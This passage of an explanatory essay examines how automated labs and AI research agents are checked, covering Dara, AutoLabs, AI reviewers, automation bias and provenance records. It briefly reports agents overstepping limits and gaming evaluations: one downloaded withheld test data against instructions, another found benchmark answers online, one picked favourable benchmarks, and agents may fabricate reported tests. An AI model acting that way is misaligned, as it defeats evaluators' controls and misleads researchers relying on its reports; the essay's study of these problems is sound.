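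An automated laboratory can turn this into a pass rule. A sample goes on to the next step only if its mass matches the expected value within a set tolerance and its NMR spectrum shows the expected signals. Suppose the two methods' mistakes are unrelated. If each method wrongly passes 10% of incorrect products, only 1% of incorrect products pass both. But if each passes 95% of correct products, only about 90% of correct products pass both, and the laboratory discards the rest.

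The two instruments can still give the same wrong answer if the problem is in the sample. If the robot swaps two vials before either measurement, both instruments will correctly measure the contents of the wrong vial. Both can also miss a trace of metal that affects the reaction.

Automatic repeats catch other mistakes, but they also raise false alarms. If a yield measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two properly made measurements of the same reaction will differ by more than 14 points about 5% of the time. A laboratory that runs 384 reactions twice and flags every difference above 14 points will flag about 18 pairs even if nothing is wrong. A third run can settle most of these cases without a person's help.

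Controls with known results help catch errors that affect a whole plate. A laboratory might include four wells of a reaction that reliably gives a 60% yield, and reject the plate if their average yield falls below 50%. This would catch a broken heater or an old bottle of solvent used in every well, but not a problem with an ingredient that the control reaction doesn't contain.

### How Dara compares several structures

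The A-Lab's critics found known compounds that could explain many of its X-ray patterns. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that looks for such alternatives automatically. Several of the program's developers also worked on the A-Lab.

Dara begins with databases of crystal structures and keeps those that contain only elements that could be in the sample. It removes duplicates and structures that calculations predict to be very unstable. The program then tries one substance at a time, adds a second to the promising ones, then a third, and so on up to five. This could mean an enormous number of combinations, so a quick comparison of the peaks first eliminates most candidates:

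score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) ÷ total measured intensity

Each term adds up the intensities of one kind of peak. A "wrong height" peak is in the right place but more than five times too strong or too weak. A "missing" peak appears in the measurement but not in the candidate's calculated pattern, and an "extra" peak appears in the calculated pattern but not in the measurement. Extra peaks count five times as heavily as missing ones because an unexplained peak in the measurement may come from another substance in the mixture, while the absence of an expected peak counts directly against the candidate. The ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ would lose points here because its expected peak at 21.1° was absent.

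Candidates with high scores go through Rietveld refinement, the slower fitting method. Dara stops adding substances when another one improves the fit by less than 2%. It lists every combination that fits about as well as the best one and groups substances whose patterns are nearly identical.

Fei and colleagues tested it against Jade, a widely used commercial program. In the first test, they mixed two or three known powders, so they knew the right answers. In the second, they used products of reactions that the A-Lab had run, and a human expert also analysed the patterns.

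| Test | What counted as a success | Expert | Dara | Jade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 known mixtures, two-minute scan | Every ingredient found and nothing added | Not tested | 18 | 16 |
| 20 known mixtures, eight-minute scan | Every ingredient found and nothing added | Not tested | 20 | 18 |
| 20 reaction products | Every peak explained | 16 | 15 | 7 |

The first test is more convincing. In the second, nobody knew for certain what was in the powders, and an analysis can explain every peak with the wrong substances. The expert had also seen Dara's suggestions, so their similar results don't show that they would agree independently. Dara failed on the same four patterns as the expert, possibly because the databases lack some of the substances. It failed on one more because it chose the wrong crystal form of yttrium oxide.

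Dara is most useful when several answers fit the data about equally well. For one sample that contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, it found four answers with almost the same score (*R*wp between 2.20% and 2.33%). All four included the same two main substances but differed in the third, which could have been quartz or one of several cobalt compounds. A program that returned only the best fit would have hidden this uncertainty. Fei and colleagues recommend measuring the elements with another method, such as an electron microscope, when the fits are too similar to choose between.

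Dara is much weaker at recognising new substances. If a substance isn't in the databases, the program tends to return a poor fit or nothing, as happened with a well-studied family of lithium battery materials. Researchers can add a predicted structure to the list, and Dara will then compare it with the known alternatives. But the program isn't meant to determine exactly which atoms occupy which positions, so an expert would still have to settle many of the disputes about disorder. It also takes little account of chemistry and sometimes suggests metallic sodium, which would have reacted with the air before anyone measured it.

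Machine checks are rarely too slow. By July 2025, Dara had analysed 2,453 X-ray diffraction patterns at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The median analysis took 89 seconds, compared with eight minutes for the A-Lab's X-ray measurement.

### From a chemist's request to robot instructions

Software can also check an experiment before it begins. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, use a robot called Big Kahuna to mix, heat, stir and filter battery materials. AZoM reports that a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning an idea into steps the robot can carry out. The lab's AutoLabs system is meant to shorten that process. The scientist describes the experiment in ordinary language, and a group of agents built on an OpenAI model translates the description into instructions for the robot, correcting its own work as it goes.

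Some corrections in this kind of system need only simple arithmetic. A program can reliably detect that 3 millilitres won't fit into a 2-millilitre vial, or that the planned amounts don't give the requested concentration. Other corrections depend on judgement, because the agent has to guess or ask if, for example, the request doesn't specify whether to add an ingredient before or after heating.

The PNNL team tested AutoLabs on five increasingly complex experiments. In the simplest, the robot had to mix naphthalene and methanol in different proportions in one set of vials. A harder one involved a reaction with more than two chemicals, several sets of vials, transfers between them, and specified temperatures and stirring speeds. Gihan Panapitiya, who led the work, said AutoLabs translated all five correctly and performed nearly as well as a scientist well trained on the robot.

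Five successes in a row is encouraging but weak evidence. A system that fails 45% of the time would still get five out of five about 5% of the time. AZoM doesn't give error rates with and without the self-checking, so it's hard to tell how much the self-checking contributes. It also doesn't give a setup time with AutoLabs to compare with the weeks the work can take now. The article says researchers can do five to ten times more experiments than by hand, but that gain comes from the robot, and they would have it with a human engineer too.

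Even a perfect translation can describe a bad experiment. The robots in the nitrogen-removal project combined two incompatible ingredients. At Ginkgo, the software accepted the plate with only glucose and ribose because the robots could run it. To catch such mistakes, the software would also need to check the plan against the experiment's purpose. For instance, it could require every well to contain DNA, because the cells' machinery can't make the protein without it.

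### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review anything written in words, including parts of research that have no formal language or standard measurement. To judge how well it does this, we would need to know the share of real errors it finds, the share of sound work it wrongly criticises, and the share of unsound papers it passes. Most of the available evidence is individual cases and benchmark results that don't give all three figures.

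AI did poorly in early tests of checking results. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that agents did worse than random guessing in certain settings of some reproducibility benchmarks. In the more recent test by Kirgis and colleagues, one AI reviewer rejected the same papers as the human experts, but another recommended accepting early drafts.

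AI review seems to work better in mathematics. Aletheia, from Google DeepMind, has one part that writes proofs and another that checks them in ordinary language and sends them back, noting any flaws it finds. In February 2026, it solved six of the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, the best result. That score measures the whole system and doesn't show how many wrong proofs the checker let through. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

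Melissa Lee's experience with one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts shows why a single verdict is hard to use. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and the output described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Lee would need that audit to find out whether the model had found an important error or raised a false alarm.

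False alarms add up in long documents. If a reviewer wrongly objects to only 1% of correct steps, a flawless proof with 200 steps will get two false objections on average. If the objections are independent, 87% of such proofs will get at least one. Someone has to look into each objection. But a more lenient reviewer could miss real errors, and Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Co-Scientist, points out that one invented claim in the middle of a long argument can invalidate everything after it.

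A reviewer also needs access to an experiment's code and records. Ding and colleagues looked at 24 systems that automate research, most of them in computing. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run logs needed to reproduce a particular result. Without those, a reviewer can judge whether a paper is plausible but can't confirm that its numbers came from the experiment it describes.

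### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a paper contains 10 errors and a checker catches 80% of the errors it is able to see. If it can see all of them, two remain. If five are invisible to it, it catches four of the other five, and six remain. For *n* checkers of this kind,

errors left = 10 × (*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.2ⁿ)

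where *h* is the share of errors that none of them can see.

| Number of checkers | Errors left if they can see all 10 | Errors left if they can't see 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5.04 |

Adding more AI checkers never brings the last column below five. A checker that catches fewer errors but works differently would help more. For example, after the first AI checker, an instrument that catches half of all errors, including half of those the AI can't see, would leave three errors, while a second AI checker would leave 5.2.

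A language model reviewing a paper can miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. The two may be the same model, or different models that learned from much of the same text. Both may rely on a published value that is wrong, or receive the same incomplete information, such as a data table with no note that two samples were swapped. Using a reviewer from another company helps make the two models less alike, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

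Nobody knows the value of *h* for most kinds of research, but a laboratory can estimate it. It could plant 50 known errors in a set of reports, have two reviewers look for them separately, and count how many both miss. If each misses ten (20%) and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about two of the 50. If both miss eight, the second reviewer adds little, catching only two of the ten errors the first missed.

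### Checking an analysis in particle physics

In particle physics, checking an analysis can take about as much work as writing it. Physicists detect the Higgs boson indirectly, by counting particular kinds of collisions in a detector and looking for more of them than known processes would produce. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and physicists increasingly use machine learning to select the interesting ones.

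Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, explain why reading the code of such an analysis isn't enough. Large trained models generally lack the mathematical guarantees that older statistical methods often had, so physicists have to test how the models behave after training. Even if every line of code is correct, the result can be wrong. For example, a program may seem to separate signal from background very well because it has learned to recognise a slow drift in the detector's calibration.

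Unlike most scientists, physicists can simulate the whole experiment in detail. They can generate data without a new particle and count how often the analysis falsely detects one. They can also add a simulated particle and check whether the analysis detects it and measures its properties correctly.

These tests can take a lot of computing time. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal about once in 3.5 million experiments. To see one false alarm that rare, they would have to simulate about 3.5 million experiments on average. At a minute each, this would take one processor almost seven years. Physicists usually avoid this by using statistical approximations, but they have to check whether the approximations are valid for that analysis.

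Each simulated collision takes one to ten seconds to produce, and a thorough analysis may need one to ten billion of them, which would take a single processor roughly 30 to 3,000 years. Grosso and colleagues report that AI models can generate collisions 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. But each collision can look realistic even if the model gets the proportions of different kinds of collisions wrong, so physicists have to compare large samples from the fast model with samples from the slow simulation before they use the model.

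Whoever designs these tests has to understand the detector, the background processes and the ways the measurement could go wrong, which is most of what it takes to write the analysis. The simulation can also contain the same errors as the agent's analysis. If it leaves out the calibration drift, an analysis that reports the drift as a particle will pass every simulated test. A second team could write its own analysis from the raw data, but that would take about as long as writing the first one by hand, and the team could still miss the drift if it used the same simulation.

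## Where do people decide, and do they catch the errors?

Machines can pass or fail a sample, but people still decide whether to run an experiment and whether to publish the result. At a sign-off point, work stops until a named person approves it. Approval alone is a weak safeguard because people can approve a plan without understanding it. In the nitrogen-removal project, chemists reviewed and adjusted the plan for 384 reactions but still missed the two incompatible ingredients.

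A person understands a step if they know why it should work and what result would show that it hasn't. A laboratory head who approves a manuscript is answerable for its conclusions, which means defending them later and correcting any that turn out to be wrong, even if nobody in the group understands the analysis. That could happen before AI, but people who did an experiment themselves usually understood at least their own part. When an agent does the work, understanding it takes extra effort, and a team can skip that effort without noticing any immediate problem.

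### How well do people check a machine's work?

The most relevant test with scientists had only eight participants. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave each scientist an hour to find errors in a paper produced by their research agent. The paper was about predicting how mutations affect proteins, and the team had altered some claims so they no longer matched the code or the logs. Four scientists had only the paper and the code. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. The other four could also question an audit agent, a separate AI system with access to the full research record. They reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched.

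The unmatched reports weren't necessarily wrong, since the paper may have had real faults that nobody planted. Each group had only four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The agent's own developers also ran the test. The scientists with the audit agent had records that the others lacked, which may explain part of their advantage. The result for the other four is still worrying, because a referee often has only the paper and the code.

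Most research on human checkers comes from medicine. Much of it concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

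Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but it also led them to change correct answers to wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

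Researchers often measure how far advice moves people with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI estimate had almost as much influence on the experts' final answers as their own first estimate. This weighting is sensible if the two estimates are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but it also means a badly wrong AI estimate moves the final answer nearly halfway towards it. Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more. They didn't adopt its errors more often, but when they did adopt one, their answers were further from the truth.

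The effort needed to disagree matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work. In a chemistry laboratory, accepting an agent's identification of a product takes one click, but purifying the product and finding out that the agent was wrong can take half a day.

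*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker effects or none. Scientists checking an experiment in their own field may therefore do better than these averages suggest, although the radiologists were also doing a familiar task.

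Checking probably gets worse as the volume of work grows, but the best evidence for this comes from software. After one company doubled its programmers' output, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes.

According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on a machine, and they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A fluent account of a reaction mechanism may therefore make a chemist less careful, while a marked-up chromatogram she can check at a glance might make her more careful. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's also reduces over-reliance, but it takes more of their time because they have to think about the problem themselves.

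### Producing more and understanding less

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists who trust AI tools can mistake access to the tools' answers for their own understanding, as well as miss errors. Scientists already depend on colleagues for knowledge they lack. They are beginning to trust AI tools in the same way, partly because the tools seem objective and don't get tired.

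Messeri and Crockett describe three such illusions. Scientists may believe they understand an explanation more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. For example, a chemist whose agent proposes only reactions that fit on a 384-well plate may forget reactions that need a gas line. Scientists may also believe that a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. If many scientists share these illusions, a field can narrow to a few methods and questions without anyone noticing, which makes it less inventive and more vulnerable to errors.

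They think more accurate models wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from how people extend trust. But they don't think scientists should avoid AI altogether.

The evidence is strongest for the narrowing. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, but that AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6%. Bisht and colleagues also gave the same hypothesis-writing tasks to 12 leading models from four providers and found that the answers converged. Neither result shows that scientists overestimate their understanding, since they may know that they are working on a narrow question. *Trusting the Tool* mentions more direct evidence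 of overestimation from office-style work with language models, in which people given fluent help felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

One response is that scientists don't need to understand everything they rely on. In a related dispute, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that we have no satisfactory account of how trust between scientists works when their results depend on AI. Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that such trust doesn't require AI to be fully transparent. Peters's point is more convincing for narrow tools than for research agents. Chemists trust spectrometers whose electronics they couldn't explain, but a spectrometer does one job, and chemists can calibrate it against known samples. An agent does hundreds of different jobs, and a good record at one is little evidence that it will do the next one well.

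*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) locates the problem in institutions. A journal or university can credit a well-written text as a research achievement even if everyone involved knows that a model only predicted the words. An overconfident researcher may do little harm if the laboratory labels the output as a lead and states what would make it withdraw the claim. This suggests that good procedures can limit the damage from illusions that nobody knows how to prevent, though it doesn't refute Messeri and Crockett.

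### Sign-off, hidden controls and random samples

Molecule.one uses sign-off points during planning. In the TEMPO project, according to Jastrzębski, chemists reviewed the model's top proposals at the end of each of three phases and wrote prompts to steer the next step. DiscoveryAgent also stops between rounds so that a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. In a test on protein data, its median correlation with the measured values was 0.551 with a scientist's guidance and 0.531 without. Queen and colleagues caution that the systems they compared also differed in their models and research budgets. The test shows at most that people can give useful direction, not how many mistakes they stop.

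Adding sign-off points can backfire if people start approving requests without reading them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend matching an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of each action. Under that rule, an agent could measure a sample again without approval, but a chemist would have to approve the first plate with a new oxidant. They also recommend checking high-stakes actions against measurements that the agent doesn't control, because an agent can reason well from wrong information about the laboratory.

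A control works best if the agent doesn't know the right answer. Queen and colleagues withheld test data from their agent for this reason and told it not to download any, but it did anyway. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round, and the team restored the work to its state before that round, blocked the websites and continued. The team also had to exclude Kosmos from the same comparison because it had found the benchmark's answers online. Answers are easier to hide in a chemistry laboratory, where someone can label the control vials with code numbers and keep the key on paper.

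Laboratories also need to choose which results to repeat. The best ones need checking because errors that make a result look better tend to push it to the top, but repeating only those doesn't show how reliable the whole campaign is. A random sample can show this, and it may also reveal reactions that worked but looked like failures. If 20 randomly chosen results all hold up, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. In the TEMPO project, chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand, none of them chosen at random.

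### Which run produced the number?

A provenance record is a log that ties each claim to the data, code, instrument run and human decision behind it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want it to include the plan, the versions of the data and models, the human approvals and the results of any evaluation. Some faults are very hard to find without such records. Detecting the four described in *The more you automate, the less you see*, for example, required logs and code.

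A common automatic check searches an agent's files for each number in its paper. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) finds that this check accepts 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers, because they are real numbers from the wrong run. If an agent reports a yield of 25% for one solvent but the figure belongs to another, the search will find "25" and pass the claim. To catch this error, the check has to establish which run the number came from. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), based on four attempts at autonomous research, recommends that checkers use the raw logs, because language models tend to mistake errors for signal and describe mediocre results too favourably.

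Queen and colleagues tested how much the organisation of the record matters. They took 50 claims from each of three research systems, falsified 25, and asked an AI auditor to find the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, the auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and only 0.268 with the claims alone. It did less well with the records of the other two systems. For example, a Kosmos report gave the coverage of one type of measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and the auditor caught the error in only three of six audits because the relevant summary just pointed to another file. These scores measure whether claims match the record, not whether the experiment itself was done correctly, for example with the right reagent.

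OpenAI and Molecule.one published a different kind of record, a 9,574-word edited account of GPT-5.4's reasoning with notes on where chemists stepped in. Jastrzębski, who isn't neutral about his own project, finds parts of the reasoning unclear or simplistic. Readers can learn who suggested what, but they can't check the account against the original log, and no test has shown that it helps anyone find errors.

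### Who answers for a published result?

Independent replication before an announcement would be a stronger safeguard. *Organic Syntheses* requires it for ordinary chemistry, but neither Molecule.one project is known to have had it. Companies that want to be first have a reason not to wait. As a compromise, a company could send the procedure to another laboratory on the day of the announcement and publish the outcome, whatever it is.

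Journals' main rule is that authors must be people. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a consensus that AI systems can't be accountable authors, and arXiv holds human authors responsible for everything in a paper. This identifies someone to ask when a result fails, but it doesn't ensure that this person understood it. Many publishers also require authors to disclose their use of AI, but these policies have done little to curb undisclosed AI writing, according to analyses cited in the Oak Ridge roadmap. The roadmap recommends software that records AI contributions automatically, so that disclosure no longer depends on the author's memory or honesty.

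### Can agents refute their own findings?

Fa and Culjak propose that agents making claims based on existing data should try to refute those claims and report the attempts. Scientists used to skip many such tests because they took time, but agents can produce both analyses and attempts to refute them with almost no effort. Journals would ask for a data and code package that runs, and reviewers could use their own agents to test it.

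In the vitamin D example, this rule would have required the agent that found a connection to try other reasonable analyses, and readers would have learned that the connection disappears in some of them. At the A-Lab, it would have required a search for known compounds that explain the same X-ray pattern. To catch a contaminated bottle or two swapped vials, the agent has to request a new experiment, because reanalysis wouldn't reveal them. Fa and Culjak want to extend the same approach to the design of experiments.

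They point to POPPER, a system that derives several predictions from a hypothesis and tests them in turn on existing databases. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. Because of this property, POPPER can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 by luck. One common conversion is

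*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.64. The e-values are 5, 5 and 0.625. Their product is 15.6, so the claim doesn't pass. If the agent leaves out the third test, the product is 25 and the claim passes. The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list of tests. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an agent that logs every test it attempts, including those that don't support its claim. Bisht and colleagues also propose a central register where teams would record AI-generated hypotheses in advance, which would make missing results easier to notice.

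POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians, in much less time. But it has only worked with existing data, and it can mistake a statistical association for a biological mechanism.

An agent can also follow the rule by choosing tests that its claim will almost certainly survive. One system showed a similar tendency in *The more you automate, the less you see*. When it was given the best published scores on various benchmarks, it tended to choose benchmarks where those scores were high. An agent could also report tests it never ran. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers that see only the manuscript couldn't tell if every reported ablation study (a test that removes one component to see whether it matters) were fabricated.

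Passing a weak test makes a claim barely more likely to be true. Suppose half of an agent's claims are true and 95% of the true claims pass its tests. If 90% of the false claims also pass, only 51% of the claims that pass are true. If tougher tests pass only 20% of the false claims, that figure rises to 83%. A laboratory can estimate how many false claims pass by giving the agent claims already known to be false and counting how many it refutes. It also helps if someone other than the agent chooses at least some of the tests.

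### A checking plan for 400 reactions

Suppose an agent is testing whether an additive improves a reaction. Robots run 180 pairs of starting materials with and without the additive, which makes 360 reactions, plus 40 controls with known results. The hours in this example are estimates. Those for repeating reactions by hand are based on the manual rate given in *Infrastructure First*, ten reactions per eight-hour day.

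| Point | What people do | Hours | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan sign-off | Two chemists each list likely problems before reading the agent's reasoning, then compare notes | 3 | Any ingredients may react with each other |
| Small trial | Inspect the results of eight reactions before the robots run the rest | 2 | The starting materials break down or no product forms |
| Hidden controls | Prepare 40 coded controls; after the run, read the instrument log and open the key | 5 | Any control is wrong and nobody can explain why |
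| Bench repeats | Repeat 20 random pairs and the five best others, with and without the additive | 40 | The random pairs often disagree with the robots' results |
| Identity | Purify eight of the products and examine them by nuclear magnetic resonance | 32 | Any product has the wrong structure |
| Analysis | Recalculate the yields from raw signals without seeing the agent's conclusion | 8 | The size of the effect differs noticeably |
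| Refutation | A chemist from outside the project chooses three tests for the robots and interprets them | 6 | The effect disappears in a test it should survive |
| Novelty | Search the literature and open the papers the agent cites | 8 | Someone has already reported the result |
| Publication sign-off | Two authors each explain and sign for a named part of the paper | 6 | Neither can explain a step |
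| Total | | 110 | |

Bench repeats and purification take about two-thirds of the time. The checks before the full run take only a few hours, and the small trial might have saved the nitrogen project a plate. If the pipeline misread one well in ten at random, all 40 controls would be read correctly only about 1.5% of the time, but the controls would not reveal a problem that affects only wells with the additive. Even if all 20 randomly chosen pairs prove correct, up to about 13% of the 180 pairs could still be wrong.

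A laboratory doesn't need all 110 hours for every campaign. If the results only help to choose the next plate, the first three checks, which take ten hours, may be enough. The rest matter when someone outside the team will rely on the claim. The total excludes outside replication, which might take another laboratory's staff a further 40 hours if they repeated five pairs with their own materials.

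### Who will recognise a bad result?

This plan works only if the laboratory has skilled bench chemists. Bisht and colleagues point out that much of their skill is tacit, so an experienced chemist may notice that a curve has the wrong shape or a result looks too clean without being able to say exactly how she knows. Papers rarely record such knowledge, so language models can't easily learn it from them. Chemists mostly acquire it by running reactions that fail, and robots and agents are taking over this kind of work.

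The DiscoveryAgent project had a similar case in biology. The agent was meant to group related genes but grouped them by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as one family, though many of them have little in common. The mistake undermined that round's conclusion and was found only in a later audit. An audit agent helped to find it, but someone still had to recognise that the grouping made no biological sense.

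Google DeepMind warns that agents could de-skill new scientists before they develop the judgement to use agents well. It suggests periods of training without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. The warning is an opinion, and no one has yet measured whether chemists who work with robots lose bench skills. The medical experiments give some reason for concern, since experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. If fewer people gain that experience, future checkers may accept more wrong suggestions.

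AI can also help people learn. In Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, Gabe Gomes, who led the Coscientist project, describes a student who joined his group with no programming background. With the help of language models, the student soon took over the computational side of research projects. But Gomes advises scientists to treat these models as tools rather than oracles because they tend to agree with the user, which is a problem when you "don't know what you don't know".

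The student could run his code and see whether it worked. A beginner at the bench gets slower and less clear feedback, and may need an experienced chemist to explain why a reaction failed. Laboratories could use the random repeats as training by having a junior chemist do them and predict each result before looking at the robot's. The repeats would take longer than 40 hours, but the laboratory needs trained people for later checks.
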